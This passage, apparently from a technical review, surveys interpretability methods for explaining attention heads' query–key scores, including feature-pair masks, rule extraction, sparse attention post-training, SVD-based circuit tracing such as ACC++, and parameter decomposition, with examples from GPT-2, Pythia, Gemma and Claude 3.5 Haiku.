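| 6 | 157 | 256 | 0.5 million |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1.5 million |

The last column is the product of the live feature counts and the 12 heads. At most about 2% of the 69 million entries join two live features. Wynroe and Sharkey estimate that the mask removed 80% to 90% of those entries, which is the fairer measure of what the mask achieved.

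The mask leaves an average of 2,000 to 4,000 entries per head, too many to read through. The list is much shorter for a single pair of tokens. With 14 to 20 active features per token, a head's score starts with about 200 to 400 feature pairs, compared with about 10,000 for a dictionary with a hundred active features per token. If the mask also removes 80% to 90% of those 200 to 400 pairs, 20 to 80 remain. The true number is probably higher, because features that are often active are more likely to be in pairs that survive.

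Wynroe and Sharkey also replaced the model's attention patterns with reconstructed ones while it ran, and the prediction loss hardly rose. The test is lenient because, as they concede, removing a layer's attention pattern does little harm compared with removing other components. The reconstructions were slightly less accurate when a head spread its attention over many tokens.

They had no firm explanation for the dead features. A layer's attention may depend on surprisingly few features, but poor training could also be part of the cause, since they hadn't used the standard technique for reviving dead features. The number of live features stayed about the same when they changed the dictionary size and the learning rate.

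### Names, dates and the first token

To see whether the surviving pairs made sense, Wynroe and Sharkey looked at sentences like the one about John and Mary. In layer 10, head 10.0 copies names into the prediction, while head 10.7 makes words that have already appeared less likely. The same feature pair was the most active for both heads. Its key feature is active on names, and its query feature is active on words that names often follow, such as prepositions and conjunctions. The two heads thus attend to names largely because of the same feature pair, but they have opposite effects on the prediction because their OV circuits differ.

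A separate query feature, active on titles that a name should follow, favours the same key feature. Head 10.0 responds more strongly to some of these query features than to others. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest this could explain why GPT-2 small has several name mover heads that look redundant. Each head may specialise in some of the contexts where a name should come next and do something else in other contexts.

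These pairs explain why the heads attend to "Mary" and "John" rather than to "store". They don't explain why a head would attend more to "Mary" than to "John", since the key feature is active on names in general. To explain that, the list would need pairs like the ones Kissane and colleagues found for head 9.9, where the query records whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

The list of pairs was most useful for interpreting a query feature that was active on a large share of all tokens. The texts on which it was most active did not reveal its meaning, but one of its strongest partners, for several heads, was a key feature active only on the marker at the start of a text. Heads often attend to this marker when they have nothing to copy, which in effect switches them off. Wynroe and Sharkey interpret the query feature as a signal that causes heads to do this. It would make sense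 for such a signal to be active often, since most heads are not needed at most tokens.

Among the features Wynroe and Sharkey sampled at random, one pair links months to earlier numbers, possibly to guess the day. Another links invitations to subscribe to earlier social media prompts. Most of the sampled features seemed to make sense, but many features and pairs remained "extremely opaque". The researchers warn that it is easy to see a pattern that isn't there in the texts that activate a feature most, and probably twice as easy with pairs.

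### Has anyone scaled it up?

Nobody appears to have trained such a mask on a larger model. When Lee and colleagues reviewed work on QK circuits in February 2026, they cited the 2024 experiment for this idea and presented their own method as one that needs neither ready-made features nor training. Wynroe and Sharkey had foreseen the obstacle that the full table has to be built before a mask can shrink it. With 24,576 features on each side, the size of a widely used dictionary for GPT-2 small, the table for one layer would have more than seven billion entries, compared with 124 million parameters in the whole model.

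In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues proposed QK diagonalization, which avoids the full table of feature pairs. A head's queries and keys pass through two separate encoders, and each query feature can interact only with the key feature of the same number. The scores of these pairs, summed and put through softmax, should reproduce the head's attention pattern. There are then no more pairs than features. The drawback is that a query feature that matches three different key features has to appear three times, unless the encoders use features with several dimensions, which the team was also trying. They described the approach as promising but were still experimenting with it.

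The nearest successor is *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which splits the query and key matrices themselves into parts. Each part reads one direction of the residual stream, and the parts are trained so that the model needs only a few of them on any given input. In one attention layer of a four-layer language model, 15 query parts and 48 key parts remained in use, so there are only 720 possible pairs. One query part is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs. This part and a key part for the word "it" together detect phrases like "it is".

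Because the model uses rotary position embeddings, a pair has a different weight for each distance between the two tokens. The largest query part is active on 96.7% of tokens and the largest key part on 99.8%. Their match raises the scores of recent tokens in most of the layer's heads, and removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. A table with one number per pair would miss this behaviour, because the pair responds to distance and hardly at all to content.

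The model has 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small, so the method improves on the 2024 experiment without scaling it up. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses a related way of decomposing parameters to study the heads involved in the sentences about John and Mary. In head 3.0, the part that contributes most to the attention from the second "John" to the first is active mainly on "John" tokens, and removing it significantly weakened that attention. The paper found no equivalent part for "Mary".

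### Turning pairs into rules

A list of pairs still doesn't show what the head does when it finds a match. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) try to explain this by attaching pairs to the features of a head's output. They trained a separate SAE on the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, took the input features from an existing dictionary for the residual stream, and looked for rules that predict when an output feature is active.

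The simplest rules are skip-grams, such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". If an earlier token activates a feature for Canadian cities and the current token is "speaks", the head promotes "English". This requires a high pair weight between the query and key features, so that the head attends to the city, and a high value score for the key feature. The value score measures how strongly the head's value matrix turns the key feature into the output feature.

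An absence rule describes an output that a head stops promoting when a particular word appears in the context. In "[Montreal] … speaks ↛ English", the mention of Montreal prevents the head from promoting "English". A real example in GPT-2 small involves a feature that is active at the end of web addresses. At the token "com", a head attends to an earlier "://" and activates the feature. But the pair weight is higher for "twitter" (0.097) than for "://" (0.079), and attending to "twitter" doesn't activate the feature. If the address contains "twitter", that word draws attention away from "://", and the feature is weaker or inactive. Luger and colleagues warned that we can't see this kind of conditional behaviour by examining one link at a time. The texts that activate the feature most strongly don't reveal it either, because they don't contain "twitter".

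Friedman and colleagues found that more than a quarter of output features have such a distractor even in the first layer, and that the share grows in higher layers. They added a word that triggers the distractor to the front of texts that activate a first-layer feature. The feature's activation fell, and fell further with each additional copy, up to four. The effect is less common in ordinary text because the distractor occurs in only 5% to 25% of the texts that match the skip-gram.

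Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. For example, one first-layer feature tends to be more active if the word "games" appears several times. A head can count because softmax divides its attention among all the tokens. If the head gives equal scores to each "games" and to a marker at the start of the text, and ignores everything else, one "games" gets half of the attention, two get two thirds between them, and three get three quarters. Friedman and colleagues show only a few examples of such rules.

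### Which heads resist the rules?

With 24,576 input features there are about 604 million possible pairs of query and key features for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues shortlist the 100 key features with the highest value scores, and for each of these the 100 query features with the highest pair weights. They rank the resulting 10,000 pairs in one of two ways:

- by the weights alone, multiplying the pair weight by the value score;
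- by a gradient, which measures how much the output feature's activation would change on sample texts if the pair counted for slightly more or less.

The test covered 100 output features per head. A list of rules predicts that an output feature is active if any skip-gram in the list matches, wherever the key feature occurred. With few rules, the gradient ranking found more of the true activations than the weight ranking did, but it also raised more false alarms. This result fits the objections to raw weights, but the gradient ranking only partly answers them, because the shortlist still comes from the weights and so always leaves out pairs with a modest weight and very strong activations.

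Friedman and colleagues report that about 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Their test was fairly easy to pass because it compared the texts on which a feature is most active with random texts on which it is inactive. Random texts rarely come close to matching a rule, so a rule that is far too broad can still score well. They acknowledge this bias.

Features of heads in the higher layers needed more rules, and the rules predicted them less accurately. One possible reason is that the SAE features in those layers are a poor basis for rules. Another is that each rule considers only one feature at each of the two tokens. Friedman and colleagues imagine a head that no single pair describes correctly. In this head, "If" and "then" attract each other, but when they are far apart, a mismatch between their positions cancels the attraction.

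The rules also assume that the feature that attracts a head's attention is the one the head moves. Friedman and colleagues mention a feature that might be active after any adjective, where position would determine where the head attends and the word's meaning would determine what it copies. The same mismatch occurs in induction heads, and would occur in a head that uses binding to find the jam's box and then copies only the letter. In these cases, the key feature that attracts attention need not have a high value score for the output feature, so the shortlist may well leave it out.

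### Retraining the model to attend less

All these methods try to simplify the description of a head without changing the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) instead train an existing model further so that its heads link as few tokens as possible, reasoning that ordinary training gives a model no incentive to use simple algorithms.

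Softmax gets in the way of this because it never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. Draye and colleagues therefore add a gate to every possible link between a destination token and a source token. Each time the model runs during training, the gate opens or closes at random, and the probability that it opens depends on the attention score:

probability that the gate is open = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score(d, s)))

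A score of 0 gives a 50% probability that the gate is open, a score of 5 about 99%, and a score of −5 less than 1%. If the gate is open, the link has its normal softmax weight, and if it is closed, nothing passes. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a target. The pressure to close gates automatically increases while the loss is below the target and decreases when the loss goes above it.

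| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended up within 0.01 of their targets. GPT-2 keeps fewer than ten links per head in a text of 64 tokens, so most tokens receive nothing from most heads. OLMo-7B, a larger open research model, also kept most of its performance on a set of standard benchmarks. Draye and colleagues trained only a small low-rank correction to its weights, which makes the procedure practical at that size.

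The retrained models are much simpler to analyse. On a task that involves copying a string of letters, 61 heads account for 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right letter, compared with only 9 in the sparse version. Across the tasks tested, the sparse models needed between 1.4 and 4.5 times fewer heads. But this also means that the sparse model doesn't work quite like the original. An account of the 9 remaining heads may describe the core of the original's method or a tidier method that the extra training produced, and we can't tell which from the matching loss.

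The sparse model's main benefit for feature pairs is that it leaves far fewer scores to explain. Draye and colleagues trained transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and drew attribution graphs for ten prompts. Accounting for 90% of a link between two features took on average 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Here a key–query pair is a link between two tokens in one head, not a pair of features. Each remaining score still breaks down into as many feature pairs as before.

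The gates should also make a single score easier to interpret. A gate depends on the score itself, whereas a softmax weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. The feature pairs that push a score well above zero therefore explain why the link is open. They don't fully explain the link's weight, because softmax still runs over all the tokens, including those whose gates are closed.

Draye and colleagues traced the features involved when GPT-2 completes the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". In the sparse model, five links in five late heads, all from the word "large" to the last token, carry 80% of the influence that the features for "large" have on the answer. In the original model, the same share took more than forty heads. Features related to "opposite" and "large" shape the keys of the five links, and features for bracketed text shape the queries.

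Draye and colleagues see this as agreeing with Kamath and colleagues' result for the opposite of "petit", and the features involved are indeed similar. But in Haiku the "opposite" features were on the query side, while here they are on the key side, at the word whose opposite the prompt asks for. GPT-2 seems to have marked "large" as the word to reverse before the last token attended to it. Draye and colleagues measured the influences on queries and keys separately, so their analysis doesn't show which query feature matched which key feature.

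## Can matching directions be found without a feature dictionary?

QK attribution and the learned mask both depend on a trained dictionary, and every dictionary misses something. When Kamath and colleagues asked how Haiku recognises "1945" as the right answer, gaps in the dictionary hid the step they most wanted to see. But a head's own matrices determine which query directions match which key directions, and linear algebra can list these directions without any training. Contrastive covariances, the method of Lee and colleagues, also avoid a dictionary, but they need prompts that differ in a chosen property.

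### At most 64 terms per score

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts. For a head's QK matrix it gives

W_QK = the sum over k of σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Here u_k is a query direction, v_k is the key direction it matches, and σ_k, the singular value, is the strength of the match. The query directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the key directions. The parts are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest. The attention score then becomes

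score(d, s) = the sum over k of σ_k (u_k · x_d)(v_k · x_s)

Each query direction interacts only with its paired key direction, so a head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 terms per score, far fewer than the thousands of feature pairs a large dictionary can give. The SVD terms also add up to the score with no reconstruction error.

Take the invented box example, in which three feature pairs had weights of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.1. If all the features have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the SVD needs only two terms:

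| Singular value | Query direction | Key direction | Term at "Z" | Term at "O" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | "asks for a box label" | "box label" | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.41 | "jam" | 0.97 × "holds the jam" − 0.24 × "holds the hat" | 3.6 | −0.9 |

The scores are still 5.6 and 1.1. The SVD has merged the two jam pairs because they share a query feature. The result is shorter, but the key direction in the lower row is now a contrast between two features. The SVD returns only lists of numbers, so the labels in the table come from knowing the features in advance.

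### Which terms matter for one pair of tokens?

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that a head usually needs only a few of its terms to attend to a particular token. They ran GPT-2 small on 256 sentences like the one about John and Mary and looked at heads that gave more than half of their attention to one source token. They treated the largest set of terms that sums to zero or less as noise and called the rest the signal. The signal usually had 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. The pattern was similar on 256 passages of ordinary text.

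The rule makes the scores look somewhat simpler than they are, because it cancels large negative terms against small positive ones. Franco and Crovella acknowledge that the negative terms help determine when a head does not attend.

The number of terms fits what each head does. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mainly uses one term. The S-inhibition head 8.6 uses about six, the same six in most prompts. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, spreads its score over many terms, which makes sense because two tokens are identical only if they agree in every respect. When a head isn't attending strongly, it also has a small, consistent set of terms, but a different one.

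These results partly answer Wynroe and Sharkey's objection to reading pair weights on their own. A term with a large singular value contributes only if both tokens have a component along its directions, so which terms matter depends on the prompt.

Franco and Crovella used the signal to find out which earlier heads had caused the attention:

1. Take a head that attends strongly from one token to another, and find its signal terms.
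2. For each earlier head, measure how much it wrote along the signal's query directions at the destination token, and along its key directions at the source token.
3. Keep the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies 70% of the total on each side.
4. If one of these heads also attends strongly to a single token, repeat the procedure from there.

The measurement must be restricted to the signal directions, because nearly every head writes something that a later head could read, and a trace that uses all the directions includes most of the model. With the restriction, head 8.6 stood out as a source for the name mover heads 9.9 and 10.0, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' account.

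The trace started from three name mover heads, and its most frequent links involved 21 heads. Wang and colleagues had identified 16 heads that a trace from this starting point could reach, and 11 of them were among the 21. The fuller trace also contained very active heads missing from their account, such as head 2.8, which attends to the verb and feeds heads 4.11 and 8.6.

To test the links, Franco and Crovella subtracted a signal from the residual stream, which typically changed the length of the vector by less than 1%. For almost all the links they tested, the model's preference for the right name fell, and it rose when they added the signal a second time. In one exception, removing signals at the input of head 9.6 lowered its attention scores as expected but improved the model's answers. The signals correctly explained the head's attention, but that attention wasn't helping the model.

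### Comparing a token with its competitors

Because softmax responds only to differences between scores, Franco and Crovella replaced the score with relative attention. If the head can attend to m source tokens,

relative attention(d, s) = score(d, s) − the average of score(d, u) over the other m − 1 source tokens

When the two box letters are the only choices, relative attention is the same as subtracting one token's list of terms from the other's, but it also works when there are many competitors.

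Relative attention is linear, so it can be split over the SVD terms and over the earlier components that wrote to the residual stream. It is positive whenever a token gets more than an equal share (1/m) of the attention. This is because the exponential of such a token's score is higher than the average of the other tokens' exponentials, which is at least the exponential of their average score, so its score is above that average.

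A token with high relative attention can still get little attention weight. If three tokens score 5, 10 and −10, the first has a relative attention of 5, but the second gets more than 99% of the weight. This happens because a very low score can offset a strong competitor's score in the average. The number of competitors also affects the weights without necessarily changing the average. Adding more boxes with the same score as "O" would leave the relative attention on "Z" unchanged, although each one would take some weight away from "Z".

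*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, NeurIPS 2025) uses relative attention to trace a separate circuit for each prompt, with a method called attention-causal communication (ACC). The conference poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines the problem as finding the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest set of directions such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written along those directions. ACC first picks the smallest set of SVD terms that adds up to the relative attention, and then the smallest set of component contributions that adds up to the same total. It needs a single run of the model and no altered prompts.

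The poster reports that the circuits perform about as well as those of earlier methods, and that changing the signals affects the model's answers. It also describes control signals that make heads attend to the start of the text. These signals were at the source token in GPT-2 and at the destination token in Gemma 2 2B. The query feature that Wynroe and Sharkey found in GPT-2 small seems to have a similar effect from the destination token. Some control signals use nearly the same direction in several heads, which an analysis of one head at a time would miss.

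### From ACC to ACC++

ACC produced large circuits, with about 7,000 links in Gemma 2 2B for sentences like the one about John and Mary. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, attribute the size to two design choices. ACC selected components and directions separately, which led to signals with more directions than necessary. It also used relative attention as a stand-in for the actual attention weight, which let irrelevant components into the circuit.

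Their improved version, ACC++, works as follows for the destination token:

1. Split the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier components, which include MLPs and the token embedding as well as heads.
2. Project each output onto each of the head's query directions. Every combination of one component and one direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate affects the actual attention weight, after softmax. The estimate uses integrated gradients, which add up the effects of small changes along a path from a baseline input to the real one.
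4. Remove the candidates in order of importance, recomputing the weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

On the source side, ACC++ changes the keys of all the competing tokens, because softmax makes them depend on one another. The table compares the average size of a circuit for one prompt. In the pronoun task, the model continues a sentence like "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", and in the year task, it completes a range with a later year.

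| Task | Model | Components, ACC | Components, ACC++ | Links, ACC | Links, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| John and Mary | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| John and Mary | Gemma 2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Pronoun | GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Pronoun | Gemma 2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |

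A smaller circuit is easier to read but may be incomplete. The procedure stops as soon as the attention weight drops below the threshold. If several signals make a head attend to a token, and removing the strongest is enough to bring the weight below the threshold, the procedure never lists the others. It also uses a rule of thumb to set the threshold and does not trace what caused an MLP to write its signal.

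Most of the signals in these circuits use a single direction, so the researchers could look for a description of each. They gave a language model the token pairs from ordinary text on which a signal was strongest and asked it for a short label. They then tested whether a judge model could use the label to tell such pairs from random ones. The median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2 small, 0.65 for Pythia-160M and 0.60 for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.76 in earlier work on SAE features. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted its label significantly more often on the strongest pairs than on random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. The researchers say the test separates signal from noise and doesn't measure how good a label is, so this is a low bar. The share was lowest in Gemma, by far the largest of the three models,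 which is not encouraging.

The labels were still good enough to show how one head works in different ways. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Name mover head 9.9 appeared in both groups but received very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal at "to", and head 9.9 matches the two signals. When the correct name comes first, the signals have vaguer labels about parallel structure in general.

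This agrees well with the feature pairs that Kissane and colleagues found for head 9.9, although ACC++ used no dictionary. ACC++ also found that the signals entering the head's query have partly opposite directions in the two orders.

Pythia's circuits depended more on the wording of the sentence than on the order of the names. In a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. The model reused the same components across languages, but some signals were specific to one language.

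### Bias terms and rotary positions

So far the score has been a plain product of two residual stream vectors and one matrix. In many models it isn't. GPT-2 adds a constant vector, or bias, to each query and key, Gemma uses rotary position embeddings, and Pythia does both. In a model like Pythia, the query is

q_d = R_d (W_Q x_d + b_Q)

where b_Q is the bias and R_d is the rotation for the destination token's position. The rotations make the effective QK matrix different for every distance, so a text of 1,000 tokens would need up to 1,000 decompositions per head.

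Franco, Rohr and colleagues avoid this by moving both complications into the residual stream vectors. They find a vector c_Q that W_Q turns into the bias, so that adding c_Q to x_d has the same effect as adding b_Q to the query. They then find a matrix M_d such that applying M_d and then W_Q gives the same result as applying W_Q and then the rotation:

W_Q c_Q = b_Q and W_Q M_d = R_d W_Q

Doing the same for the keys gives

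score(d, s) = (M_d (x_d + c_Q))ᵀ W_QK (M_s (x_s + c_K))

The matrix in the middle is now the same for every pair of positions, so one SVD per head is enough. The note *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* uses a projection from three dimensions to two to illustrate why this works. In that example, shifting or rotating a point before the projection gives the same result as doing so afterwards.

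The trick requires that W_Q can produce every query, and W_K every key, from some residual stream vector without enormous entries. A matrix's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least it stretches a vector, measures how close it is to failing this requirement. The condition number was below 1,000 for every head in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and usually far below.

Position still matters because a key direction is now applied to the rotated vector. The same word can have a different component along that direction at a different position, which makes the direction harder to label by its meaning.

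### Are these directions features?

The SVD always returns directions at right angles, whatever the head is doing, so it may seem surprising that any of them are meaningful. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when we should expect them to be.

They added an attention head to the toy model of Elhage, Hume and colleagues and trained it to attend when one particular feature was present at the destination token and another at the source token. With 20 features in ten dimensions, the trained head's QK matrix had one large singular value, whose query and key directions lined up with the two features. These two features also became orthogonal to all the others. In a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 feature pairs to detect, every pair lined up with its own pair of directions.

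For a single pair, they proved what training should produce. If x_1 is the query feature that matters and Σ_X is the sum of x_i x_iᵀ over all query features, the head's query direction is proportional to

Σ_X⁻¹ x_1

and the key direction has the same form. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, this is simply the direction of x_1. Otherwise, it tilts away from x_1 to avoid responding to other features that overlap with it. The SVD then finds a good detector for the feature, which is not quite the feature itself. One can undo the tilt by multiplying by Σ_X, but that requires knowing all the features, which is what the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

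Real features are not evenly spread. On a scale where zero means perfectly even, SAE features in GPT-2 small scored between 10 and 55, while the theorem guarantees approximate alignment only for values well below 0.5. In a toy experiment with unevenness of up to 50, the average cosine similarity between features and directions still stayed above 0.75. This corresponds to an angle of up to about 41 degrees, so the directions may match the features only roughly. The test was also favourable, because the features that mattered to the head had been at right angles before the distortion was added. In another toy experiment, alignment survived rotary position embeddings, even for a feature pair whose match depended on distance.

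The evidence from real models is indirect. If directions line up with features and only a few relevant features are present, a few SVD terms should account for the relative attention. The researchers checked this in Pythia-160M at many points during its training, using heads that matter for sentences like the one about John and Mary. The relative attention became concentrated in fewer terms as training went on, and by the end one to four terms were typically enough to reach the full amount. This concentration disappeared when the researchers rotated the directions at random but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values alone cannot explain it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the directions with known features in a real model.

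They also don't show what happens when features overlap, as they normally do under superposition. If two query features are not orthogonal, the SVD cannot return both of them unmixed. The toy model mostly avoided this problem by moving the features apart. A language model can't do this as easily, because many heads and MLPs use the same features.

A head may also need to match more feature pairs than it has dimensions. The researchers tested this with a head of five dimensions and up to ten pairs. The most important pairs still got their own directions, but all the rest shared the direction with the smallest singular value, so the head could match a query feature from one of these pairs with a key feature from another. This would matter for real heads if they behave the same way, because in Pythia the largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values.

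That last finding also counts against the common shortcut of examining only the strongest directions. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) takes the top three singular directions of each of a head's four matrices and treats both signs of each direction as separate features, because the SVD doesn't determine the sign. This gives 12,288 features for a model with 512 heads. The paper then finds the texts on which each feature is most active and has a language model describe the feature from those texts, as if it came from an SAE.

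Unlike a dictionary, the SVD needs no training and leaves no unreadable error terms in the score, but its directions are probably harder to interpret. Training pushes an SAE towards features that are rarely active, which tend to have recognisable meanings, while nothing in the SVD favours directions that people can describe. The SVD can also make gaps in an explanation harder to notice. A large error term shows that a dictionary is missing something, but the SVD assigns that part of the score to its own directions, which may look like any others.

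### Splitting weights into rarely used parts

Parameter decomposition also takes its directions from the model's weights, but doesn't require them to be at right angles. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares its method, VPD, to an SVD that can have more parts than the matrix has dimensions. As in an SVD, each part reads one direction and writes one direction, but the parts may overlap, so in principle there is room for features in superposition.

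Without the right angles, there are infinitely many ways to split a matrix, and VPD uses training to choose one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the main requirements:

- The parts, together with a small remainder, must add up to the original weights.
- On any given input, the model should need as few parts as possible. A separate network predicts which ones it needs at each token.
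- Removing the other parts, fully or partly and in any combination, should leave the model's output unchanged.

During training, an adversarial search looks for the combination of removals that does the most damage. Without this search, two parts judged unnecessary might cancel each other out, so that removing both does no harm but removing only one does.

VPD splits the query and key matrices of a whole layer, so a single part can affect several heads. For example, one query part raises the scores of recent tokens in most heads of a layer. An SVD of each head would give a separate version of this direction for each head, and researchers would have to recognize that the versions are related. VPD is therefore well suited to studying attention superposition, although its results so far come from a four-layer model.

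*Weights Read and Write Features* argues that such methods are hard to scale because they learn largely from the model's final output, which is far removed from the matrix they are splitting. Its method, ASPD, learns from the output of that matrix instead. ASPD also ties each part of the weights to a feature of the residual stream and switches that part on only when the feature is active.

A language model saw five text examples and had to pick the one that didn't belong to a part of an MLP matrix in Gemma 2 2B. It was right 62% of the time for parts found by ASPD and 20% of the time for parts found by VPD, which is chance. ASPD also did clearly better than VPD on an attention matrix in Qwen3-8B. But that matrix writes a head's output, so the test concerns what heads copy and not where they attend.

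In GPT-2 small, ASPD recovered parts of the circuit for the John and Mary sentences without being given any information about that circuit. Parts in heads 3.0 and 5.5 that respond to repeated names feed a part in the S-inhibition head 8.6. To connect a query part to a key part, the method needs a separate formula for each head, because both write into the space where that head compares them. ASPD learns its features by reconstructing activations, so it again relies on a dictionary and has the errors that the SVD avoids.

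## Is one attention head a short list of feature pairs?

Some of the heads described so far seem to need only a few feature pairs. Eight pairs explained most of the variance in the scores along one path into name mover head 9.9, and two pairs accounted for much of the effect when Haiku completed "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Every head may look like this once someone separates its unrelated behaviours. Alternatively, some heads may compute a relation between two tokens, such as "belongs to a different country", that uses many dimensions at once and can't be reduced to a short list of pairs.

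### A long list can have a low rank

A head's pair weights form a table with a row for each query feature and a column for each key feature. The length of the list is the number of cells that matter. The table's rank is the number of independent pairs of query and key directions needed to reproduce it, which can be much smaller than the length of the list.

Suppose a head has 1,000 query features, one for each three-digit number, and they all match a single key feature, "the token is 1". The list has 1,000 entries, but the rank is 1, because W_Q can send all the query features to the same direction. We can replace the list with one pair, "three-digit number" with "1", without losing anything.

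If each of the 1,000 query features instead matches only the key feature for the same number, the list is just as long, but the rank is 1,000, so no single pair of directions can replace the list. We can still describe the head briefly as "attends to the same number", but this describes a relation between the tokens rather than a property of either one.

### Short lists in a small model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the weights of a four-layer model into parts and gives the best evidence that a head can be a short list of feature pairs. Head 1 in layer 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, mainly because of a query part and a key part that are nearly always active and together favour recent tokens. The same query part also matches a key part that is active on brackets, punctuation, line breaks and a few common words such as "the". This second match is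 strongest for tokens further back. It directs attention to the last boundary in the text's structure, which helps a model close a bracket or continue a list.

One query part and two key parts thus account for two of the head's behaviours. These parts also act in most other heads of the layer, over different ranges. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back. More selective query parts also interact with few key parts. The query part for forms of "to be" interacts with two, whose roles mostly overlap.

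The model has only 67 million parameters, and distance and punctuation are about the simplest things a head can match. The heads that Luger and colleagues examined in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a harder test. Their tool, HeadVis, shows a head's attention patterns across a broad sample of text and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens.

### Rhymes, years and line widths

HeadVis can sort heads by an induction score, a head's average attention to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. Early-layer heads with high scores mostly copy literally. In the middle layers, Luger and colleagues found heads that match more loosely, pairing words across languages, opposites, items at the same place in two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". The induction score misses these matches because it counts only exact repeats.

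The head that matches "gleam" with "dream" by their "ee" sound belongs to this looser kind. If it handles other rhymes the same way, it needs a feature pair for each sound, and the attribution for "gleam" would show only one of the pairs that together represent the relation "rhymes with".

Another head comes from earlier work on how Haiku decides where to break a line. It attends from one line break to the previous one and so helps to compute the width of the line. On ordinary text it does two other things as well:

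- Haiku's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- The tokenizer also splits long words, and the head attends between the pieces, for instance from "ability" to "interpret".

To check whether these are separate behaviours inside the head, Luger and colleagues collected its queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs. The researchers use PCA to suggest hypotheses, because a direction with a lot of variation may have no effect on the attention score. Here the clusters matched the behaviours seen in the tokens, and few examples fell outside the three groups.

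The years behaviour looks like the low-rank case, but the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attributions pair a key feature for "1" with a query feature for the particular three-digit ending, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed the limit, which the researchers found by changing the year in a fixed prompt. Each attribution correctly explains one year, and a person reading several of them guesses a rule for the rest. Here the guess was wrong for 13 of the 1,000 years.

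### Polysemantic without superposition

The line-width head is polysemantic but not necessarily in superposition, because it can write information about years in one direction of its output and information about line widths in another.

The head could also be in superposition, if other heads carry part of each behaviour. Luger and colleagues haven't determined which is the case, and they point out that a method for decomposing attention has to handle both. They would like someone to find weights for three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original head's output. Nobody has reported doing this. If it worked, it would support the first view for this head, to the extent that each of the three pieces has a low rank.

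### One template, many features

The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions is harder to classify. None of the texts that activate it most contain a multiple-choice question, which is unsurprising because such questions are rare in ordinary text. PCA gave one continuous cloud with no clusters.

Luger and colleagues compared QK attributions for three kinds of text: a multiple-choice question, a function that classifies sentiment, and a dialogue between two speakers. Each time, a query feature for being about to produce certain content matched a key feature for content that the model had marked as relevant. The OV circuit then copied what was stored at the attended token. But the features were different in each text. For example, the query feature for answering multiple-choice questions is never active together with the key feature for sentiment.

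The head may have one behaviour, or many that share a template. To find out, the researchers multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix, W_K, and looked for other features that W_K maps close to it. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, which are nearly at right angles to "correct answer" in the residual stream. They found the same pattern on the query side. Their best guess is that the head has a single behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

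They also suspect that this behaviour has a high rank. I think the closeness of the key features is evidence against that, since features that W_K maps to one direction need only one dimension.

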